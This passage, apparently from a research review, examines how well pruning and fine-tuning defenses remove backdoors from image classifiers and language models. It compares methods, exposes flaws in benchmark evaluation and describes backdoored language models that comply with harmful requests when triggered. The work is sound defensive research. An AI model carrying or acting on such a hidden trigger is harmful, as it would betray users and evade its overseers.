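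The tasks may also share more neurons in some layers than in others. When Li and colleagues restricted their method to the first of the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18, it removed 56 neurons, clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 73.4%, and the BadNets attack then succeeded 10.0% of the time. When they restricted it to the last block, it removed 55 neurons, clean accuracy rose slightly to 93.6%, and the attack succeeded 6.5% of the time. Early layers usually detect simple features, such as edges and colours, that many classes need, so a neuron there is more likely to be useful for something besides the trigger.

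### What average accuracy hides

Clean accuracy is an average over all test images, so it doesn't show which images the network gets wrong after pruning. On CIFAR-10, a drop of 2 points could mean that every class lost 2 points, or that one class fell from 93% to 73% and the others didn't change.

The target class is probably at particular risk of losing useful neurons. Repairs are meant to delete neurons that make the network assign images to that class, and some of those neurons may also help it recognise images that really belong there. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier observation that targeted backdoors reduce accuracy most on the target class, even before repair.

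The standard measures might not show this damage. If pruning left a Tiny ImageNet network unable to predict the target class, its attack success rate would be 0%, and losing one of the dataset's 200 equally common classes would lower clean accuracy by at most half a point. Accuracy on triggered images wouldn't reveal the problem either if the test leaves out images from the target class.

Few papers on backdoor pruning report accuracy by class. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues all give clean accuracy as an average. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet have equally sized classes, so results on them don't show how pruning affects rare classes. Researchers also seldom report calibration, which measures whether, for example, answers given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. They don't usually check whether a pruned network is less accurate on blurred or noisy images.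 Pruning could therefore preserve average accuracy and still make a network less reliable in use.

Accuracy on triggered images is more widely available, and it can show damage that the attack success rate does not measure. In their 2025 tests, Dunnett and colleagues measured how far this accuracy fell below the network's original accuracy on clean images. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning with 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 16.7%, but the median accuracy shortfall was 56.9%. Apparently, many triggered images were no longer classified as the target class but were still misclassified.

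### Retraining shared neurons

Fine-tuning after pruning can recover clean accuracy, whether it was lost because the scores misranked neurons or because the pruned neurons served both clean inputs and the backdoor. Clean images activate these shared neurons, so the neurons receive gradients during fine-tuning, which may also weaken the backdoor. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for why fine-tuning helped against their pruning-resistant backdoors. The table shows the attack success rates.

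| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The full procedure lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign result supports the explanation, because fine-tuning alone left the ordinary backdoor with a success rate of 92.1%. But the speech result does not support it, because fine-tuning alone worked slightly worse on the shared backdoor than on the ordinary one. Adding pruning reduced the success rate from 52% to 0%, so pruning probably removed some neurons that the backdoor needed.

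Fine-tuning can therefore change a shared neuron's function, but clean images don't directly train the network to ignore the trigger. Lin and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning can revive the backdoor. In a mild example from Li and colleagues, their method removed a BadNets backdoor, and fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 92.6% and the attack success rate from 0.2% to 3.8%.

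### Changing part of a neuron's behaviour

Two tasks can share a neuron but depend on different weights in it. Lin and colleagues' method zeroes only the weights that changed most during unlearning, so it can preserve some of a shared neuron's function on clean inputs. It still loses some clean accuracy, which fine-tuning then has to restore.

Wang and colleagues leave all the weights alone and limit how strongly each neuron can activate. They replace a neuron's activation a with

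min(a, z)

where z is an upper bound, the same at every position in a channel. If a neuron never exceeds 3 on clean images but reaches 5 on triggered ones, a bound of 3 preserves its clean behaviour and removes part of the trigger's effect. Deleting the neuron would have removed both.

Wang and colleagues choose the bounds without using the trigger. Because backdoored networks tend to be unusually confident, they look for artificial inputs that give each class the largest lead over the runner-up. They then adjust the bounds to shrink those leads while keeping the network's outputs on clean images nearly unchanged. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of Fine-Pruning, listing attack success rates first and clean accuracy in brackets. Chessboard is a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

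| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning, 500 images | Bounded activations, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% (91.6%) | 86.5% (91.8%) | 2.2% (88.4%) |
| WaNet | 96.3% (90.9%) | 0.4% (90.7%) | 4.2% (88.0%) |
| Clean-label | 94.1% (88.7%) | 13.8% (84.6%) | 1.7% (86.2%) |
| Chessboard | 99.3% (91.3%) | 55.5% (90.7%) | 26.2% (87.9%) |

After bounding, the network correctly classified 84% of images with the BadNets trigger, compared with 11% after Fine-Pruning. Bounds worked less well against the chessboard pattern, and the success rate varied between networks with a standard deviation of 36 points. This trigger raises activations only slightly above their clean range, so a bound low enough to block it also blocks normal activity. Bounding solves the problem of shared neurons only if the trigger activates them more strongly than clean images do.

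An extension of bounding avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy by keeping both the original and the bounded network. If the original network's top class loses an unusually large part of its lead in the bounded network, the defender treats the input as triggered and uses the bounded network's best alternative class. Otherwise, the defender keeps the original network's answer. This cut the chessboard attack's success rate to 0.5%, with clean accuracy at 89.1%. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and controlled training. The strongest version of this attack succeeded 53% of the time against bounding alone and 2.3% against the extension, but the attacked network had a clean accuracy of only 78%, which might make a buyer suspicious.

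### Masks that test both tasks

The invertible masks that Dunnett and colleagues introduced in September 2025 allow for sharing explicitly. For each channel, the method learns a mask value a and a sharing value s, both between 0 and 1, and combines them into two masks:

mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s · σ(k(½ − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(½ − a)) + s · σ(k(a − ½))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k, set to 20, makes the rise steep. If s is 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. If s is 1, both keep it. The method works as follows:

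1. Learn a and s so that the network still classifies clean images normally under the mask but fails on them under the inverse mask.
2. For each clean image, find a perturbation that changes the original network's prediction and produces the same change under the inverse mask. This perturbation stands in for the trigger.
3. Update a and s so that the masked network gives perturbed images their original class, while still meeting the conditions in the earlier steps.
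4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, gradually adding a penalty on s to limit the number of shared channels.

Dunnett and colleagues ran 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives the median attack success rates and, in brackets, the share of its original clean accuracy that the network lost. For comparison, it includes FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons.

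| Clean images per class | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Invertible masks | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% (0.0%) | 71.1% (0.0%) | 5.6% (17.3%) | 4.6% (19.0%) |
| 10 | 25.2% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) | 4.7% (9.8%) | 4.8% (3.6%) |
| 100 | 16.7% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) | 4.2% (6.5%) | 3.3% (0.0%) |

The two older methods left so much of the attack in place that they had probably pruned too few neurons, so their zeros don't show that they chose the right ones. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra accuracy loss of their method marginal, but 17.3% with two images per class is hard to call marginal. The masks do better on triggered images. With two images per class, accuracy on those images was 38.9% below the original clean accuracy, compared with 55.3% below for FT-SAM.

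In every setting, at least 87% of channels were shared, with a sharing value above one half, so neither mask could remove them. The masks therefore protect shared channels but don't separate the two functions inside them, and they can stop an attack only if it also needs some of the channels that can be pruned. On Tiny ImageNet, runs with more prunable channels tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.93 depending on the architecture. CIFAR-10 showed no such pattern, perhaps because a network needs fewer channels to distinguish only ten classes.

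Some of the backdoor may survive in the shared channels. In ten tests on GTSRB, an attacker who could query the repaired network and adjust the trigger brought the average success rate back to 60%, about the same as for FT-SAM. But an attacker with that much access might also fool a network that never had a backdoor, so the result doesn't prove that the original backdoor survived.

The method is also sensitive to the penalty on s. Against an input-aware attack on GTSRB, raising it from 10 to 15 increased the attack success rate from 1.1% to 52.1%. The accuracy loss barely changed, so a defender watching clean accuracy would not notice the increase. Early tests on vision transformers were mixed, with median attack success rates below 7% for BadNets and BPP but between 67% and 73% for the input-aware attack.

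### Protecting critical neurons

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-Guard*, start by choosing the neurons to keep. They assume that backdoors mostly use neurons that contribute little to clean predictions. Their method has three stages:

1. **Grade the neurons.** Trace each prediction on a clean image back through the network to estimate every neuron's contribution. In each layer, the top quarter gets grade 2, the next quarter grade 1 and the rest grade 0. Combine these into a grade for each class, then give the neuron its highest grade from any class.
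2. **Train the critical set.** Keep all neurons with grade 2, about 30% of the network, and add randomly chosen neurons with grade 1 until the set reaches 60%. Try several such sets and choose the one with the best accuracy. Then switch off the other neurons and train on clean images.
3. **Restore accuracy.** Train a sparse network and a full one together on clean images. They share their feature-extracting layers but have separate classifiers, and each learns to match the other's outputs. The defender keeps the sparse network.

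Using a neuron's highest score from any class is a sensible precaution against damage that doesn't show in averages, because it protects neurons that matter to only one class. But it also protects a backdoor neuron that helps recognise clean images of the target class, which is the kind of neuron that the clean and backdoor tasks might share.

On CIFAR-10, CL-Guard reduced the success rates of eleven attacks to below 8%, with a reported average of 2.58%. Average clean accuracy hardly changed, from 92.50% to 92.48%, but the Dynamic, WaNet and BPP networks started less accurate than most of the others and improved by 1 to 3 points during the repair. Without them, average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average success rate of nine attacks was 2.11% after the repair, and clean accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.54%. FT-SAM left average attack success rates of 8.04% on CIFAR-10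 and 33.45% on Tiny ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues gave every defence 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and reported clean accuracy only as an average.

The choice of neurons contributes to these results, since replacing the critical set with random neurons raised attack success and lowered clean accuracy. But it doesn't solve the problem of neurons that serve both the backdoor and clean images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some backdoor neurons may remain in the critical set, and argue that training weakens their connections to the trigger. For those neurons, CL-Guard relies on retraining, as Fine-Pruning did. A direct test would use networks, such as those in *BDefects4NN*, with backdoors planted in neurons known to be important for clean images.

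## How is backdoor removal measured, and why do published results disagree?

Most papers summarize a backdoor repair by the attack success rate and clean accuracy that remain afterwards. With a pruning method, both depend on the number of neurons removed, so one pair of values describes only one stopping point. Plotting both measures against the share of neurons pruned shows whether stopping a little earlier or later would have given a similar result.

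Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning on four architectures and plotted clean accuracy and attack success against the share of neurons pruned. On ResNet-18, the BadNets attack failed only after they had pruned 5% of the neurons, but on MobileNet-V2, pruning more than 5% greatly reduced clean accuracy. They also plotted the results against the mask threshold. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 kept clean accuracy high and attack success low on all four networks, so they prune by threshold rather than by a fixed share.

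Pruning more neurons can also make the attack success rate rise again. When Wu and Wang shortened the mask training from 2,000 steps to 20, the rate was 6.3% with 4% of neurons pruned, but it rose again once more than 10% were pruned. Zheng and colleagues saw the rate return to 100% for some attacks when they set their threshold so low that almost every channel was removed. A network with so few channels left may assign every image to the same class, and if that is the target class, the attack appears to succeed every time.

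### The defence effectiveness rating

To compare many repairs at once, benchmarks often combine the two numbers into a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the drop in attack success rate and ΔACC is the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. If a repair cuts attack success from 99% to 2% and clean accuracy from 93% to 92%, the rating is (0.97 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.98. An unchanged network scores 0.5.

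The rating gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy. In the same example, a repair that left attack success at 9% and did not reduce accuracy would score 0.95, as would one that cut attack success to zero but lost 9 points of accuracy. Few users would be indifferent between the two. A repair that wrecks the network can even score higher than no repair. If a ten-class network classified every input as "cat" and cat was not the target class, attack success would be 0% and clean accuracy 10%, giving a score of 0.58.

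The two max functions turn negative changes into zeros, so a repair that raises clean accuracy gets the same rating as one that leaves it unchanged.

### What happens to triggered images, and for how long

Wu and colleagues also defined a second rating, the robust improvement rate. It has the same form as the DER but replaces the drop in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class.

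Attack success and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to neither the attacker's target class nor the correct class. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this share was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). A repair that looks complete on CIFAR-10 may leave many more triggered images misclassified on a harder task.

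These measures all describe the network immediately after the repair. If the owner fine-tunes it again later, the backdoor can return, as it did for BadNets in Iwahana and colleagues' pruning tests. Detecting this requires measuring attack success again after some ordinary further training, which the standard protocol does not include.

### Stopping rules and oracle thresholds

A real defender can stop pruning when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, as in Fine-Pruning, or prune to a fixed threshold or share of neurons. A researcher working with a known backdoor can also try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest attack success. This is an oracle threshold, because choosing it requires knowing the backdoor.

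Published comparisons can easily end up using information that a real defender wouldn't have. According to *TARE*, BackdoorBench's version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning picks its threshold by attack success on the test set. Li and colleagues tuned the older defences to perform their best against each attack. This is fair to the older defences in that it protects them from badly chosen settings, but a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

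Pruning can work much worse without the oracle. *TARE* describes tests of Adversarial Neuron Pruning on 14 networks with BadNets backdoors, using a rule that allowed clean accuracy to fall by two points. The rule stopped pruning too early, so attack success fell to 5% or below in only 3 of the 14 networks and still averaged 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons instead succeeded in 5 of 8 networks, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and left two of the networks unusable.

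Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a known backdoor in a network of their own, tune the removal method on that network, and use the same settings on the suspect one. Their preferred trade-off coefficient of 0.2 worked for both BadNets and Blend. But the approach depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the planted one, and Wu and colleagues found that the settings of three pruning methods, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, had a very strong effect on attack success and accuracy.

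### One defence in three papers

Fine-Pruning is the usual baseline in this literature, so its results can show how far papers agree. The table gives attack success rates after Fine-Pruning, with clean accuracy in brackets. All three papers used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images.

| Attack | Wu and Wang, 2021 | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | Li and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.34% (92.18%) | 2.97% (92.18%) | 15.11% (88.15%) |
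| Clean-label | 3.40% (91.91%) | 93.21% (91.02%) | 24.38% (88.75%) |
| Blend | 65.39% (92.40%) | 3.24% (90.92%) | 68.22% (85.21%) |
| Input-aware | 20.73% (91.57%) | 21.33% (87.04%) | 41.73% (83.28%) |
| WaNet | Not tested | 1.03% (92.07%) | 68.92% (86.35%) |

Published results differ on whether Fine-Pruning nearly eliminates a clean-label backdoor or barely weakens it. The ranking of methods also varies. Against Blend, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an attack success rate of about 0.5% in the 2021 and 2023 papers, far below Fine-Pruning's rate. In the 2022 paper, it left 5.03%, slightly more than Fine-Pruning did.

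Li and colleagues' networks ended up with lower clean accuracy and higher attack success than Wu and Wang's on every attack that both papers tested, so different stopping points on the same curve can't explain all of the disagreement. The definition of attack success doesn't explain it either. Wu and Wang leave out images that already belong to the target class, as do Zheng and colleagues. Li and colleagues must have done the same, because they report rates as low as 0.2%, and counting correctly recognised target images would have added several points.

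The 2022 figures need particular caution. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and neural attention distillation, which trains a network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, have the same accuracy and attack success to two decimal places against three of the seven attacks. This is very unlikely for two unrelated methods. The table gives distillation an average attack success of 4.30%, but its seven entries average 3.67%, so at least one figure is wrong. The text also describes Fine-Pruning as the best defence against the clean-label attack, but the table gives it the worst result, an attack success of 93.21%, compared with 0.39% for plain fine-tuning.

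A second table in the same paper, which compares poisoning rates, appears to have its rows in the wrong order. Its results for 1% match the main results almost digit for digit, but those are supposed to be for 10%. The worst clean-label result is also at 1% in the text but at 10% in the table. None of this shows that Channel Lipschitzness Pruning fails, but the paper is weak evidence that the method beats its rivals.

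### Small settings with large effects

The three papers also gave Fine-Pruning very different amounts of retraining. Wu and Wang fine-tuned for 2,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs, or about 80 steps with 500 images in batches of 128. Less retraining could explain why the clean-label attack survived in their test, but not why the Blend and WaNet attacks were so much less successful than in the other two papers. The Blend trigger also varies between papers.

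The learning rate alone can determine the result. *TARE* tests ordinary fine-tuning at three learning rates and Fine-Pruning at three pruning shares on the same 14 BadNets networks. A repair counts as successful here if it leaves the attack success rate at 5% or less.

| Repair | Successful repairs | Mean attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
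| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| Fine-Pruning, 20% of neurons | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
| Fine-Pruning, 30% of neurons | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |
| Fine-Pruning, 40% of neurons | 14 of 14 | 1.4% |

Depending on the learning rate, fine-tuning looks either useless compared with pruning or just as good. Even the same nominal learning rate gives different results in different experiments. In Wu and Wang's experiments, for example, fine-tuning at 0.01 left a BadNets attack success rate of 11.7%.

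The measured success of a repair also depends on the poisoning rate. In Wu and colleagues' tests of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and two related repairs, attack success after repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. To explain this, they examined the clean-label attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had little left to correct and changed the network's activations only slightly. At 10%, the network classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more. A defence tested only at 10% may therefore look better than it would against an attacker who poisons less of the data.

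Results also vary by chance. *TARE* reports training 11 WaNet networks from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Before any repair, the attack success rate was at least 93.8% in eight of them but only 37% to 75% in the other three. Clean accuracy was normal in all 11. At that rate, researchers who train a single WaNet network have a more than one in four chance of testing their defence on a weak backdoor.

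### What the large benchmarks found

Benchmarks remove some of these differences by running every method in the same code. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences in the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and four architectures. They ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings across these settings, though not every possible combination.

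The ratings appear as a heat map, with no ranking of the pruning methods. They differ more clearly between attacks and between datasets than between defences. Most defences removed BadNets easily, while Blend, one of the oldest attacks, was difficult to remove on all four datasets. Ratings were much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning generally left more of the attack in place as the poisoning rate rose, whereas its inventors had found that the rate made little difference.

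*TARE* reports a starker contrast using the same code. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and attention distillation brought attack success to 5% or below in all 33 runs against BadNets. They did so in 1 of 69 runs against Blend and three other attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, so papers that lead with BadNets results are presenting the easiest case first.

Dunnett and colleagues concentrated on repairs in their 2024 benchmark and varied how much clean data the defender has. They tested 16 repairs in 288 scenarios, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They repeated each test with ten random choices of clean images, since a defender with two images per class may be lucky or unlucky. To compare networks that start at different levels, they express the cost as a fraction of the original accuracy:

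accuracy reduction ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A 3-point loss is 0.03 for a network that starts near 93% but 0.05 for a Tiny ImageNet network that starts at 58%.

They conclude that most newer methods brought no substantial improvement over two seminal ones, either in overall performance or in consistency. In the group's 2025 tests of invertible masks, on the same 288 scenarios, median attack success was far lower after fine-tuning with FT-SAM than after two older pruning methods, Adversarial and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. However, FT-SAM lost much more accuracy when it had only two images per class.

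Studies that share a codebase also share its mistakes. Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings for all eight attacks, and the settings for three of them turned out to have a flaw that distorts the accuracy figures.

### Repairing a network that was never poisoned

*TARE* (October 2026) objects that when a repaired network loses two points in the clean-accuracy column, some of the loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Retraining any network on a few hundred images, or deleting some of its neurons, is likely to lower its accuracy. The name refers to the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts to find the weight of the goods.

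The method trains a twin for each poisoned network, with the same architecture, training recipe and random seed but without the poison, and runs the same defence on both. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so its twins are trained on 50,000 images of which ten are poisoned, and a twin is used only if attack success stays below 5%. With the Blend attack, ten poisoned images raised attack success to between 11% and 16%, so the Blend twins were trained with only one.

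The accounting takes three lines:

reported cost = poisoned network's accuracy before the defence − after

tare = twin's accuracy before the defence − after

interaction = reported cost − tare

The interaction is the extra accuracy that a network loses under the defence because it was poisoned. The table gives averages in percentage points over up to 11 BadNets networks on CIFAR-10. I-BAU and SAU are fine-tuning methods that train on images altered to fool the network.

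| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Every defence in the table made the twins less accurate. Fine-Pruning lowered their accuracy from 93.71% to about 92.66%, a loss that would be missed by measuring only the poisoned networks, which gained 0.22 points. The poisoned networks gained because they started lower, at 91.64%, and the retraining that follows pruning raised them to about 91.86%.

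This matters to defenders because they often don't know whether a network has a backdoor. If the chance of one is p, the expected cost of a defence is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

With p = 0.1, fine-tuning loses 0.22 points on average and Fine-Pruning loses 0.92. The usual table, which assumes p = 1, ranks Fine-Pruning ahead of fine-tuning. This reversal held up only for BadNets, not for WaNet or Blend.

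The tare also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In separate experiments, Fine-Pruning's tare on never-poisoned networks was 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and 0.28 with all of it. Two papers that used different amounts of clean data would therefore report different results for the same defence, even if neither network had a backdoor. The stopping rule also affects the tare. Without the oracle threshold, the tare of Adversarial Neuron Pruning rose from 2.49 to 6.44 on the BadNets twins and from 1.78 to 6.79 on the WaNet twins.

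### A learning rate that never fell

BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate when it trains models with the WaNet, input-aware and BPP attacks. This is why Lin and colleagues' repair seemed to raise clean accuracy for WaNet and the input-aware attack. The settings for all three attacks schedule reductions at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training stops after 100 epochs, before the first reduction takes effect. The attacks' original code used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

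To test whether this mattered, *TARE* swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the accuracy of the undefended twins and, in brackets, the average tare, in points, of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and attention distillation.

| Training recipe | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls gradually |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 91.50% (−1.84) | 94.18% (+0.78) |
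| BadNets | 91.09% (−2.08) | 93.71% (+0.50) |

In 131 of 132 comparisons, whether accuracy rose or fell after the defence depended on the network's training schedule, not on the attack. The defence completes the training of an unfinished network, which raises accuracy, but slightly damages a properly trained one. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks differed by as much as 31 points before fine-tuning or attention distillation, and by no more than about 3.5 points afterwards. The accuracy change reported for these two defences therefore reflects the network's starting accuracy more than the difficulty of removing its backdoor.

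The learning rate schedule also affected attack success. The same three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs when the learning rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it did not. A training detail that seems harmless can therefore change both of the numbers that papers report.

The DER conceals the problem because it counts accuracy gains as zero. Across five defences on the leaderboard, this happened in 13 of 15 results for the three affected attacks and in none of 25 for five attacks whose networks were properly trained. Of 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark, two use the affected networks to claim that repair does not reduce accuracy. One proposes Lin and colleagues' weight-change method, and the other, CGD (2025), reported a 3.4-point accuracy gain on WaNet. On twin networks that had no backdoor, CGD still gained 2.43 points, but it lost 0.41 points when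 the twins were trained with the corrected schedule.

### Limits of the twin

Poisoned BadNets networks started with accuracy 2.06 points lower than their twins, and a defence may behave differently on any network that starts lower, whatever the reason. *TARE* tried to estimate this effect by lowering the starting accuracy of clean networks in two ways. At the same 2.06-point gap, adding noise produced an interaction of −1.14 points, while training on less data produced one of +0.41. Because the two estimates differ even in sign, it is unclear how much of the interaction comes from removing the backdoor, and *TARE* does not correct for the starting gap.

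The tare also doesn't change which defence works best against a given attack, since every defence starts from the same poisoned network. It does affect comparisons across attacks and claims that a defence does no harm. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60 points, and the oracle may choose different thresholds for the poisoned network and its twin, so their treatment may differ slightly.

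The experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a few convolutional architectures. Some predictions recorded in advance were wrong. At a 1% poisoning rate, most of the attacks failed to implant a working backdoor, which made the planned comparison impossible. A single reader counted the affected papers.

Training twins also takes extra computing and requires knowing which images carried the poison. A researcher can often substitute a clean network trained independently with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, attention distillation and SAU, the substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning and three other defences whose results vary more from run to run, it was off by 1.58 to 6.79 points, which is too much for a single substitute to be useful.

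### What a sound evaluation should report

For a pruning method, the most informative result is the full pruning curve, with a mark where a stopping rule that never uses the trigger would have ended pruning. If the best point on the curve is much better than the marked point, the ranking is sound but the stopping rule needs improvement. A second curve, with neurons pruned in random order and the same fine-tuning afterwards, would show how much the importance score contributes.

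At the marked point, the evaluation should report attack success excluding target-class images, robust accuracy, and clean accuracy for each class. It should measure attack success again after further training on clean data. It should also report whether clean accuracy rose or fell and by how much, alongside the change that the same defence causes in a never-poisoned network with the same clean-data budget.

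A comparison of defences should test each attack on several independently trained networks, confirm that the backdoor works before the repair, and report a range of results instead of a single average. The attacks should include both BadNets and Blend, at poisoning rates of 10% and of 1% or less, on at least one dataset with 100 or more classes. Researchers should tune every defence with equal effort, preferably on attacks that don't appear in the final test, and publish the resulting learning rates, numbers of steps and thresholds.

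## Do importance scores remove backdoors from language models?

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so a backdoor in it usually has a single target class. An attacker can train a language model to produce almost any kind of text. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, covers four behaviours: answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, adopting a strongly negative tone, labelling harmful messages as safe, and disparaging one particular person. The last needs no inserted trigger because it activates whenever a prompt concerns that person.

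Some image defences check every class for signs that it is the target, but nobody can check every possible text this way. The essay *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender therefore has to know what the attacker wanted. A model that answers in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, but it is harmless, and a search for any hidden behaviour would find many like it.

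### Heads and feed-forward neurons

Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. An attention block has several heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (the sum of exp(qᵢ · k) over all tokens that i can attend to)

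The head then outputs the weighted average of the values. Pruning a head removes that output. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 model that researchers often use to classify text, has 144 heads, so each is a much larger unit than a channel in an image network.

The feed-forward block contains neurons in the usual sense, but in many recent models each one multiplies two weighted sums:

a = φ(g · x) × (u · x)

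Here g and u are two sets of weights, and φ is usually a smooth function. The activation a can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so dormant neurons are harder to identify than in a ReLU network.

### Pruning attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways to choose heads for removal. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their main score is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's key weights, added up over batches of clean data:

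s = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_key‖

The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data and compute the score of every head.
2. Prune the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time.
3. When validation accuracy falls below 85%, restore the most important heads from the last step and stop.
4. Apply the same pruning to the original suspect model and fine-tune it for three epochs.

The other strategies change the score or the training. One adds penalties on large weights to the gradient method. Another prunes the heads with the lowest variance, removing 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in deep ones. A third removes random heads from several copies of the model and combines the copies. The reinforcement-learning strategy usually removes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes picks one at random. The Bayesian strategy randomly switches off parts of the network, measures how much each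 head varies, and removes those that vary least.

The two attacks have no trigger word. HiddenKiller rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or poetry. The table gives the label flip rate (the share of negative sentences that the model classifies as positive), with clean accuracy in brackets. PURE is an earlier defence that prunes low-variance heads and normalises attention.

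| Repair | HiddenKiller | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% (91.9%) | 35.4% (92.3%) |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4% (91.5%) | 28.2% (91.3%) |
| PURE | 34.5% (91.6%) | 29.5% (91.7%) |
| Gradient size | 31.7% (91.6%) | 30.3% (91.3%) |
| Gradient size with weight penalties | 33.6% (92.7%) | 31.6% (91.0%) |
| Variance by layer | 37.4% (92.6%) | 33.0% (92.5%) |
| Random heads, combined copies | 37.5% (92.4%) | 32.3% (92.6%) |
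| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% (92.7%) | 28.1% (92.8%) |
| Bayesian | 37.4% (92.6%) | 29.5% (92.6%) |

The best pruning strategy beat fine-tuning at a higher learning rate by 1.6 points on one attack and 0.1 points on the other. The fine-tuning results varied by almost 4 points between runs, so these margins are little evidence that choosing which heads to prune helped. Pruning random heads gave about two fifths of the gradient method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on HiddenKiller and three fifths on StyleBkd, although some of this gain may have come from combining several copies of the model.

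It is also unclear how much of the backdoor remained, because even a model without a backdoor would misclassify some sentences after such heavy rewriting, and Chapagain and colleagues don't report how many. The defender in these tests has 60,570 clean training sentences, nearly 90% of the dataset, whereas defenders of image models usually have 1% or 5%.

### Are quiet heads or sensitive heads suspect?

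The gradient method assumes, as Fine-Pruning did, that the backdoor is in parts of the network that clean inputs barely use. A small key gradient is weak evidence that clean inputs barely use a head. Like other gradient-size scores, it depends on scale. Doubling a head's key weights and halving its query weights halves the key gradient without changing the model's output. A head can also have a small key gradient because nearly all its attention is already on one token. When a token's attention weight is 0.5, the weight changes with the token's score at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At a weight of 0.99, the rate is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. A head that always puts nearly all its attention on one useful token could therefore be among the first that the method deletes.

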